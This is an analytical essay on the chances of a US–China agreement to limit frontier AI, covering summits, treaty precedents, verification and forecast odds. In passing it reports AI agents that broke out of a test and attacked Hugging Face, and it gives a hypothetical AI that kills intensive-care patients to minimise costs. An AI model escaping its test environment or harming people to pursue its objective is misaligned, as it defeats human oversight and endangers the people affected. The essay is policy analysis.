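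Another of the workshop's scenarios, "Gatekeeper", has a global agreement and no disaster. An international organization controls the only superintelligent system, and an agency like the IAEA stops anyone from building a rival. The organizers designed the scenarios to differ from one another, so they aren't evidence of what participants thought likely. They do show that people at the workshop could imagine limits arriving with or without a disaster, although in "Gatekeeper" the limits arrive after somebody has built the most dangerous system.

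Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, expects a series of alarms rather than one disaster. In 2021 McCluskey defined a *fire alarm* as roughly anything that would make 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, the author of a well-known book on AI alignment, sounded at the time. An event could meet this definition without killing anyone. In a 2026 review of *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments agree to slow AI, McCluskey judged that the world was approximately on track for alarms scary enough to produce such an agreement. McCluskey had little confidence in this forecast and worried about how long the first nuclear agreements had taken.

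Elmore considers educating the public before an incident more important than the incident itself, which comes close to reversing the usual assumption. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that this would minimize costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people argue about whether doctors should have kept those patients alive.

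Elmore's hospital example is invented, and the Hugging Face investigation took only weeks. But if prior persuasion matters this much, "after a disaster" and "without one" are not fully separate alternatives. An agreement signed after a disaster might result more from the years of argument that preceded it than from the disaster itself.

### How an agreement could come without a disaster

Scientists could persuade governments directly, as they largely did over CFCs. Finke points out that leading AI figures from both the United States and China signed a 2023 statement on the risks of advanced AI. The Center for American Progress argued in 2026 that a letter signed by people building frontier models should get the attention of policymakers in both countries. Warnings from people who would lose money from a slowdown are harder to dismiss than those from campaigners.

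Officials in the two countries are also developing similar rules without a disaster to prompt them. According to GCSP, a Chinese framework has a special tier for advanced systems, and a bipartisan American bill drafted in June 2026 would define the most powerful systems by a comparable amount of training compute. GCSP considers 10^26 to 10^27 operations a workable shared threshold and finds the strongest agreement on testing models before release. A shared threshold would save negotiators time, much as the 1962 draft did for the test ban. But a country's domestic rules don't limit its rival, and more than three years after the 2023 statement there is still no agreement. Expert consensus seems to help more with drafting a treaty than with creating the urgency to sign it.

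Visible AI capabilities may create more urgency. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists who expected an early restriction on an AI release gave two reasons, neither of which involves a disaster. They pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had already arrived, and to European Union powers that took effect in August 2026. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, which suggests that capabilities alone can prompt officials to act quickly.

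The same case shows the limits of this route, since the government acted alone and against foreigners. Panelists who expected restrictions to come later reasonably argued that if a company holds back a model, the government doesn't need to step in.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that some people would support a halt because of mass unemployment or misuse, even if they weren't worried about AI with the wrong aims. Voters notice unemployment without an investigation. A government that slowed AI alone to protect jobs might lose whole industries to its rival, so it would have a reason to want the rival to slow down too.

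This route depends on large job losses that people blame on AI. In a June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson thought the public was uneasy about unemployment that had not yet appeared and might never appear. He also saw little sign of a US–China arms control agreement on AI. McCluskey's median date for a large labor market shock is 2031, assuming no regulation. McCluskey expects American politicians to face pressure to cap the number of robots before then, but expects less pressure on the Chinese government, which would make a joint cap harder to negotiate.

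The last route is mutual fear of losing the race. A government that isn't sure of winning may prefer an agreement that guarantees a draw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) works out when such an agreement would be stable. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth nothing. Without an agreement, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. A country that cheats and has a probability *P* of winning can expect 0.9 × 1.5 × *P*, or 1.35*P*. That is more than 1 only if *P* is above about 74%, so a country gains by cheating only if it is quite confident of winning.

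Fear of catastrophe has surprisingly little effect on the threshold, which would fall only from 74% to 67% if the 10% were zero. The value of winning matters far more. The paper describes a value of 1.5 as reasonable, but says it would be between 2 and 10 if governments valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount. The threshold is 56% at a value of 2 and 11% at a value of 10, where a country with even a modest chance of winning would cheat.

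*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which presents another mathematical model of the race, supports the idea that payoffs matter more than fear. In this model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so each side still wants to be first however bad the disaster would be. A warning shot could speed up the race if each side thinks it is more likely than its rival to succeed. It would slow the race only if it were bad enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm or sharing out the winner's profits.

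The two models differ on the effect of fear partly because countries face different choices in them. In the first, countries can keep an agreement that avoids the catastrophe, so a greater danger makes the agreement more attractive. In the second, they can only choose between leading and following. Even the first model shows only when countries would keep an agreement they already had, not how they would come to sign one.

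An American lead of about two months should leave both governments unsure of winning, which favors an agreement. But leaders may value victory very highly. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters in July that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." For a president who believes that, winning is worth much more than 1.5, and even a fairly small chance of it could be a reason not to sign.

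## How much does a thaw between the United States and China change?

The thaw of 2026 got Washington and Beijing talking about AI, but it has not produced any limit on AI development. Nobody appears to have forecast how likely a substantive agreement would be if relations improved. The Cold War suggests that a thaw helps, mainly by keeping negotiations going long enough to finish. A thaw does much less to solve the hardest problem, checking a rival's AI work without learning too many of its secrets.

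### Three summits in six months

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they committed to "build a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that the White House added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", a phrase missing from the Chinese accounts. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two versions and concluded that the governments meant different things by stability, with the Americans presenting a set of deals and the Chinese a doctrine.

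The September summit produced an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which both use these phrases and nearly match. The White House wrote that the next exchange would come "by November", and China's State Council wrote "in November". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls it artificial intelligence throughout. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

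None of this limits development. On the day the September talks opened, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi, by contrast, said the two countries should keep AI development "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as some openness to setting boundaries. But Xi didn't propose a specific limit, and a country slightly behind has more to gain from restraining the leader.

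Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who called this one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement is broader than the Biden–Xi declaration of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, because "involved" could mean choosing every target or approving a plan that an AI system wrote. Neither government seems to have published an agreed text, so a strictly worded forecasting question might not count it. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI and doesn't limit what companies may build.

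Trump also said that he and Xi wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation and wouldn't allow it. He may be willing to accept a very light shared rule, but his statements give little reason to expect a limit on training.

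The improvement in relations now looks more sustained than it did in September. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he hadn't done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. A joint Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November to work on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods on each side. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December.

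The rivalry over AI itself has not eased. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Around the May summit, a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)). Officials on both sides have mostly kept these disputes out of the AI talks, which has protected the talks but left out the computing power that a substantive agreement would probably have to cover.

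### Whether the channels work

Bessent set out American plans for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of decisions (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. The dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

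Some Chinese expectations were more specific. In October Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account run by Chinese state television, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that negotiators had little time in September and left the details for November. It wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report.

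They had not publicly settled any of this by the Shenzhen summit. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published the day before the summit began, found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the September talks, the main dispute was over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and Beijing didn't want Washington to decide that alone.

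The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why the threshold matters. The US government could have treated it as a domestic matter, but the Chinese government would surely want to know about AI agents that can escape a test and attack outside systems.

It isn't clear whether the November session took place. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on what the talks should cover next, still described the session as planned for that month. Neither government seems to have published an account of one since. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, but if they agreed on anything important, they would have had good reason to announce it.

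There is also no public sign that either side has used the incident channel, and older US–China hotlines give some reason to doubt that it would work in a crisis. The two countries' defense ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined his American counterpart's call. A channel like this depends on the relationship between the two countries, so it may fail when it is needed most. The current thaw gives officials a chance to practice using it before a crisis.

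### What the forecasts can and can't tell us

The closest thing to a forecast conditional on US–China relations is the 2023 pair of TikTok questions, which concerned a step likely to worsen those relations. No one seems to have published odds on an AI limit from both shortly before and shortly after any of the summits, so we don't know how the summits affected forecasters.

The June 2026 Metaculus forecasts already reflect part of the thaw. A few weeks after the Beijing summit, forecasters gave a 9% chance to a US–China agreement limiting frontier AI before 2029. If they thought relations had, say, a 60% chance of continuing to improve, news that this had happened could raise the 9% to at most 15%, and it would reach 15% only if an agreement were impossible without the improvement.

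Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) were also cautious after the September summit, though they didn't give odds. They considered substantial cooperation unlikely anytime soon but thought modest steps could lead to more. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, said both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in global competition makes joint action very difficult.

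Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) also includes a 7% forecast for a weaker kind of agreement, a shared US–China framework for testing the safety of AI models by the end of 2027. This is the same market whose 25% price came from no trades. An automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions produced the 7%, with a short rationale. The system counted 632 days until the deadline, so the forecast dates from about 8 April 2026, before all three summits. It isn't conditional on a thaw, and it deserves about as much weight as one person's considered guess.

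To meet the terms, the two governments would have to name a specific framework in a joint document. A promise to recognize each other's separate tests wouldn't count, nor would the exchange of good practice that Bessent described.

A 7% chance over 632 days is about 4.1% a year. By early December 2026 about 390 days remained, so at the same rate the forecast should have dropped to 4.4%. A 7% forecast would be right today only if the yearly chance had risen to about 6.6%. Such a rise is plausible because the governments now have a dialogue in which they could write such a framework, but no new forecast confirms it.

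A thaw can also change a forecast by revealing what governments want. The forecaster in the first section saw a 45% chance that Washington and Beijing were willing to make a treaty, and so put the chance of one by 2030 at 20%. Suppose willing governments had an 80% chance of producing a thaw like this one, and unwilling governments had a 50% chance because they want trade too. The thaw would then raise the probability of willingness to 57% and the treaty forecast to about 25%.

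But the forecaster has also heard Trump resist guardrails. Suppose a willing government would talk this way 30% of the time, perhaps as a bargaining tactic, and an unwilling one 70% of the time. The probability that the government is willing then falls to 36%, and the treaty forecast falls to 16%, below where it started. These inputs are invented, and the calculation ignores the time that has passed, but it shows how the odds of a treaty can fall even as the relationship improves.

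### Did détente bring arms control?

Détente was the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union that lasted for most of the 1970s. It produced the first limits on the superpowers' long-range missiles through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In August 1968, the two governments were about to announce the talks when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and President Johnson cancelled the announcement. The talks began in November 1969 and took thirty months.

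They also survived President Nixon's order in May 1972 to mine North Vietnam's harbors, where Soviet ships were docked. Two weeks later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still received Nixon in Moscow and signed the agreements. By then both men had invested a lot in better relations, and neither wanted to lose a nearly finished deal.

Détente was only one of the reasons for SALT, and SALT was itself a large part of détente. The Soviet Union had caught up in numbers of missiles, so a freeze would no longer lock in an American lead. Both sides also had satellites that could count missile silos. Friendlier relations in 1960, before either change, would probably not have led to the same agreements.

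A comparison with agreements between more hostile governments helps to separate these factors.

| Agreement | Relations at the time | How the parties could check | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Months after a nuclear crisis | Sensors outside the other's territory | Still in force |
| SALT I and the missile-defense treaty, 1972 | Détente | Satellites | The defense treaty lasted until 2002 |
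| SALT II, 1979 | Détente failing | Mainly satellites | Never ratified, mostly observed until 1986 |
| US–Soviet missile treaty, 1987 | Improving fast | Inspectors in both countries | The United States left in 2019 |
| US–North Korea nuclear deal, 1994 | Months after the United States considered bombing | Inspectors in North Korea | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | No US–Iran diplomatic relations | Inspectors in Iran | The United States left in 2018 |

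The treaties that limited both superpowers' most valued weapons are the closest match for a substantive AI agreement, and they came during better relations. Rivals can also make agreements without trusting each other, but those examples are less similar. The test ban needed no inspectors, and in the North Korean and Iranian deals, one side accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for fuel or sanctions relief.

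These treaties are too few to establish a firm rule, and the history of the United States and China is a counterexample. Relations improved for most of the period between Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 and the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, and the two countries worked together to monitor Soviet missile tests from western China. But they never agreed to limit their weapons, partly because China's nuclear arsenal was so much smaller that Beijing saw no reason to freeze it. In 1998 they promised not to aim nuclear missiles at each other, but neither could check that the other had kept the promise.

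China's position in AI is closer to the Soviet Union's nuclear position in 1972 than to China's own in the 1980s. The United States leads by perhaps a few months, so a cap would not leave China permanently far behind. This small gap is a better reason than friendly summits to expect a thaw to help this time.

Even so, a thaw has to last long enough to produce an agreement. If negotiations on AI limits began in January 2027 and took as long as SALT I, they would finish in July 2029, half a year after Trump's term ends. Worsening relations can also keep a signed treaty from being ratified. President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, but after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one.

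### The problem of inspections

Two rivals could often reach the same balance of power for less money if both agreed to build fewer weapons, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) offer an explanation that depends surprisingly little on how well governments get along.

They argue that monitoring reassures each government that the other isn't cheating, but also shows the inspecting side where the other's weapons are, how they work and where they are vulnerable. Even if both sides would prefer limits, they can agree only if some level of monitoring is enough to catch cheating and still safe for the country under inspection.

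Coe and Vaynman tested this on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, on the great powers between the world wars and on the Cold War superpowers. Together these cases account for nearly 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The fear can be reasonable. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein.

An invented example shows how much goodwill can do. Suppose a country gains 3 from undetected cheating and loses 2 if it is caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 60%, since 0.4 × 3 equals 0.6 × 2. Suppose also that each side gains 1 from the agreement, and that inspections certain to catch any cheating would expose secrets worth 4, with weaker inspections exposing proportionally less. Each government will then accept at most a 25% chance of detection, less than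 the 60% needed to deter cheating.

In this example, if a thaw halves each side's fear of what the other would do with its secrets, the highest chance of detecting cheating that governments will accept rises to 50%, which is still too low for an agreement. If a new inspection method also halves the amount that inspectors learn, governments could accept inspections that catch all cheating, and an agreement becomes possible.

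SALT I fits the argument well. It limited missile launchers, which satellites could count without revealing much about how the missiles worked, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't see. Both countries then fitted their missiles with several warheads each and added thousands of warheads to their arsenals under the agreement.

The 1987 missile treaty is harder to explain by monitoring alone, because the Soviet Union had rejected foreign inspectors for decades and then accepted them. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations clearly mattered. But the treaty also made inspections easier by banning a whole category of missiles, so any such missile was a violation and nobody had to count permitted ones. At the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, American inspectors couldn't tour the production lines, but they checked what came out of the gates, using X-ray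 images where a banned missile might be hidden inside a permitted one.

AI looks harder to inspect than missile silos. To know whether a data center's chips are training a forbidden model, inspectors would need information about the software, or at least about how the chips work together. Some of that information could help a rival copy the model or sabotage the data center. Civilian and military AI also use the same chips, so banning one category wouldn't simplify inspections as it did in 1987. The equivalent of the gates at Votkinsk would be a device that shows only whether a training run exceeds the limit, but the less intrusive methods still need years of research.

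Another weakness of goodwill is that secrets a country reveals during a thaw stay revealed if relations worsen, so each government has to consider the other's future leaders as well as the current one. At Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That offers little reassurance to an official deciding whether to let inspectors into a data center, because it doesn't cover later leaders.

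The first exchanges are likely to avoid anything sensitive. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects cooperation to start with limited technical information and warns that distrust could slow even that. Governments could reasonably begin with methods for testing models, because they can compare many of these without revealing the models themselves. Such exchanges could help the two sides agree on what a limit should measure, though they would not verify that either side was complying with it.

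### Hawks, doves and urgency

A leader who wants an agreement must also win support for it at home, and a reputation for toughness can help. Nixon had built a career on opposing communism, so few Americans could accuse him of being naive about Beijing or Moscow. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this in survey experiments with Americans. Respondents had more confidence in an overture to a rival when a hawkish president made it, whether or not it succeeded.

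The US Senate seems to respond similarly. Kreps, with Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, argued in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that dovish presidents have to offer more, often defense spending, to win approval for arms control. President Obama, for example, promised about $85 billion for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking votes for a 2010 treaty with Russia, which passed by 71 to 26. Reagan, who was much more hawkish, won approval for the 1987 treaty by 93 to 5.

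Trump's toughness on China probably gives him some of this advantage. It would be valuable for a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate, because Republican senators would find it harder to oppose him than to oppose a Democratic president. But his hostility to AI regulation makes him unlikely to propose a limit on AI. An agreement without the Senate would be quicker, but a successor could drop it, as Trump dropped the Iran deal.

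A thaw could also reduce the urgency that leads governments to negotiate. The test ban and the hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, when both leaders had feared war, and friendlier governments may feel they can wait. They may also avoid difficult subjects to protect the relationship. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting there could show results and build trust. If the presidents can call each summit a success by announcing soybean sales, they have less need for an AI agreement.

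But a thaw reduces the two countries' fear of each other, which is the main reason they race, without necessarily reducing their fear of AI. If better relations make winning the race less valuable, an agreement becomes more stable, as in the first mathematical model of a race in the previous section. So a thaw may make the two governments less eager to start negotiations but more likely to keep an agreement they reach. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether something else, such as an AI incident, keeps leaders worried about AI.

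### A year with both incidents and a thaw

In 2026 relations improved while AI incidents multiplied, so the year can't show how much each contributed to the diplomacy. The dates overlap closely.

| 2026 | US–China diplomacy | Incidents and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Beijing summit in May, agreement to hold AI talks | US forces nearly board a Chinese ship after an AI error |
| July | News of the planned AI dialogue on the 21st | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face break-in on the 21st |
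| September | AI talks in New York on the 20th, then the Washington summit | CNN reports the ship incident on the 18th, an Anthropic researcher resigns |
| November | Shenzhen summit | – |

The ship incident is particularly hard to interpret. According to Huxiu's retelling of a CNN report, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were ready to board when a senior analyst rejected the assessment. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it wasn't aware of the matter.

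CNN's story came out two days before the September talks, and Huxiu suggests that it helps explain why AI got its own channel, though neither government has made that connection. American officials would have known about the error months before the public did, possibly before the May summit, so the order of public events is an unreliable guide to what influenced them.

The break-in can't have caused the dialogue, because the presidents had already agreed to hold it. Asia Times (2026) notes that Reuters reported the plan on the same day as OpenAI's announcement. The break-in could still have influenced the dialogue's content, since runaway AI agents are a natural topic after July. Before the summit, Bessent said that the two sides wanted a common understanding of major risks such as these, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

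A comparison with 2023 and 2024 suggests that the thaw mattered more than the incidents for the 2026 outcomes other than the incident channel. Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, after a bad year for relations, and agreed to hold talks on AI. Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, and a declaration on human control of nuclear weapons followed that November. A weaker thaw, without any AI incident on the scale of the break-in, had led to a dialogue and a promise much like those of 2026. The incident channel is the main addition, and the outcome most likely to be partly a result of the incidents.

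The lack of a substantive agreement in 2026 is even weaker evidence. Suppose a government official believes the chance of such an agreement is 1% in a normal year and 6% in a year with both incidents and a thaw. The chance of no agreement is then 99% in a normal year and still 94% in a year with both. The official should therefore remain almost as confident that the combination helps, and would have learned nothing about whether the incidents or the thaw matter more.

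## Do short AI timelines make an agreement more or less likely?

Short timelines probably make an agreement more likely by a fixed date such as 2030, but less likely before transformative AI arrives. Fear of imminent AI raises the chance of an agreement in any given year, but short timelines leave fewer years to reach one. A government that expects powerful AI soon also has a stronger reason to try to get it first, which could cancel out the effect of that fear.

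### Fewer years, better odds in each

Suppose transformative AI is twelve years away and the chance of a substantive agreement is 3% a year until then. The total chance of an agreement before transformative AI is 1 − 0.97^12, or 31%. If transformative AI were three years away and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 9%. For the total to stay at 31%, the yearly chance would have to be 11.5%, nearly four times as high.

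| Years until transformative AI | Yearly chance of an agreement | Chance within three years | Chance before transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| 3 | 6% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 15% | 39% | 39% |

In the second row, fear doubles the yearly chance of an agreement. A forecaster who moves from the first row to the second should nearly double the odds of an agreement within three years and nearly halve the odds of one before transformative AI. The Metaculus treaty questions have calendar deadlines, so those forecasts could rise even as the odds of an agreement before transformative AI fall. These numbers are invented and leave out the time governments need to negotiate.

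They also assume that governments with a long timeline are no more worried in the last year than in the first. It seems more realistic that governments would become frightened as transformative AI approached, whenever that was. Suppose the chance of an agreement is 12% in each of the last three years before transformative AI and 2% in each earlier year. The short timeline then gives a 32% chance of an agreement and the long one gives 43%, because the long one has the same three years at 12% plus nine years at 2%. On this assumption, an agreement is always less likely on a short timeline, unless the short timeline has some other advantage.

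Short timelines might make an agreement more likely because fast progress gives people less time to get used to each new danger. An early agreement may also be easier to check. Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so two governments could track almost all the chips. But chips and algorithms improve every year. A system that takes a city-sized data center to train today might later need only a university's hardware, and then nobody could be confident that a rival wasn't training one in secret.

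The fear also depends on what leaders believe about timelines, and they could be wrong. If they don't believe that AI is coming soon, a short timeline mostly just leaves less time to reach an agreement. Suppose transformative AI is three years away, but there is only a 40% chance that the two governments believe it. Suppose also that the yearly chance of an agreement is 15% if they believe it and 2% if they don't. The total chance of an agreement over the three years is then 19%, well below the 31% in the twelve-year case.

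### How soon forecasters expect it

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, with disastrous results. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress a lot. Before this update, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

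The group has also revised its forecasts in the other direction. Its director, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare in August 2026 that his median was 2027 when he and his colleagues started writing *AI 2027* and 2028 when they published it. He said it reached 2030 toward the end of 2025 and was back to about 2028 by August.

Metaculus forecasters expected slower progress in June 2026, with a median of February 2033 for the first general AI system. That forecast predates the news behind the November update, so the gap may have narrowed since. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thinks people who expect superintelligence to be nearly all-powerful are making a basic mistake.

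This disagreement makes an agreement harder to reach, because people who think superintelligence is decades away have little reason to accept a slowdown now. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and isn't sure which side is right, suggested that the two sides list events that would show AI had become dangerous, such as unemployment above 25% or an extraordinarily bad pandemic. They would promise in advance to consider a slowdown if enough of those events happened. Both sides could accept this, skeptics because they don't expect the events to happen and worriers because they do.

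Zvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep the promise, because AI developers have already crossed several supposed red lines with little hesitation. Buterin meant it for the public debate about AI, and two rival governments would find it even harder to hold each other to such a promise. But it would at least let people who expect different AI timelines support the same text.

### A deal in 2029

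The most detailed account of an agreement under short timelines is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The group calls the agreement "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the winner offers China a deal the following year. According to Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, the trigger is a series of "Mythos moments", named after the Anthropic model that alarmed officials in 2026. Because of these, the US government comes to believe it is losing control of events, while its analysts keep warning that if the US slowed down alone, China would overtake it. So even people with very short timelines imagined a deal that didn't depend on a mass-casualty disaster.

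The two countries would ban the rapid, automated self-improvement of AI systems. New AI research would take place in data centers that inspectors from both countries could watch, and companies would have to publish their methods. If the deal broke down, either government could destroy the data centers built after it. In the scenario, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily try to seize them and the owner would destroy them before it succeeded.

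China agrees partly because it shares America's fears and partly because it is behind, so an agreement that guaranteed a tie would improve its position. A short timeline strengthens the second reason, because a gap of a few months could become permanent if AI research is about to speed up enormously. The country that is behind then has good reason to want a freeze, whereas it could hope to catch up if the race had fifteen years left.

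The same reasoning is weaker if China is already catching up. Replying to a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the scenario's authors conceded that China would then have less reason to sign, as it would if Beijing didn't see how much a few months could matter. But a narrowing gap would give the United States more reason to want a deal. In August, Kokotajlo put the American lead at about six months, while Metaculus forecasters expected a lead of about two months at the start of 2027. On Kokotajlo's estimate, China still has reason to want a deal.

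### What the authors think the odds are

The authors consider Plan A unlikely. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that they give a 5–20% chance to Plan A "or something like it". Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%.

Both ranges could be right. "Something like it" covers more outcomes than Plan A, so it should have somewhat higher odds. At least one author, Kokotajlo, also raised his estimate for Plan A over the summer, from 15% to 18%, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Lawfare's interviewer. The 3–15% range therefore probably describes the authors' original estimates for Plan A, and the 5–20% range describes later estimates or estimates for a looser version of the plan.

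Kokotajlo's change is a rare example of a forecast from both before and after an AI incident. It is easier to interpret alongside the other options in the scenario:

| Plan | What the United States does | Kokotajlo's odds before the break-in | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to proceed slowly | 15% | 18% |
| B | Slows down and tries to hold China back by force, sabotage or export controls | – | – |
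| C | Slows down by a few months, but stays ahead of China | – | – |
| D | Races as fast as possible | 30% | 20% |
| S | Agrees with China to shut AI development down | – | – |

Plan D lost ten percentage points and Plan A gained only three, so the other seven must have gone to some mix of Plans B, C and S and outcomes outside the list. The summer's events made Kokotajlo much more doubtful that the United States would simply race, but only slightly more hopeful about this particular deal. Besides the break-in, the new evidence included an open letter from AI company employees. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the letter especially encouraged him and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

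According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but is worth pushing for, partly because a weaker version would still help. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Greenblatt as one of six authors. He came second out of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest in forecasting AI.

The lettered plans resemble an earlier set by Greenblatt, who sorted plans by how much political will they would need. In his version, Plan A needs a strong international agreement, and Plan B needs the US government to act without one. Plan C needs only a leading company willing to use up its lead on safety, and Plan D relies on a small group of worried employees inside a company that mostly doesn't share their concern. Less political will leaves less time to make AI safe.

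The authors' odds are close to those of other forecasters. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance of a US–China limit on frontier AI before 2029. Plan A demands far more than such a limit, which should lower its odds, but the authors' reported odds have no deadline, which should raise them. The comparison doesn't suggest that people with short timelines have given up on an agreement. This is weak evidence, though, because there are only six authors and they spent a year on a plan they want governments to adopt.

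The odds also predate the November update, which fits badly with the scenario's dates. Kokotajlo has guessed that going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take a few months to a year. If automation comes in 2027, superintelligence could follow in 2028, before the president who makes the deal in the scenario takes office in January 2029. President Trump, who has resisted limits on AI, would then have to make the deal.

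### Would the deal last?

Friedman reports that the scenario's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, puts the figure at about 50% and attributes it to a colleague's supplement on how such deals decline.

Spread evenly over ten years, a 48% chance is about 6.3% a year. Combining the 48% with Kokotajlo's 18% gives a deal like Plan A about a 9% chance of being signed and then surviving for ten years in good condition. The 9% is the product of two people's estimates, so it is only a rough guide.

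The precedents Alexander mentions suggest a similar range. The START and New START treaties together limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years after it took effect.

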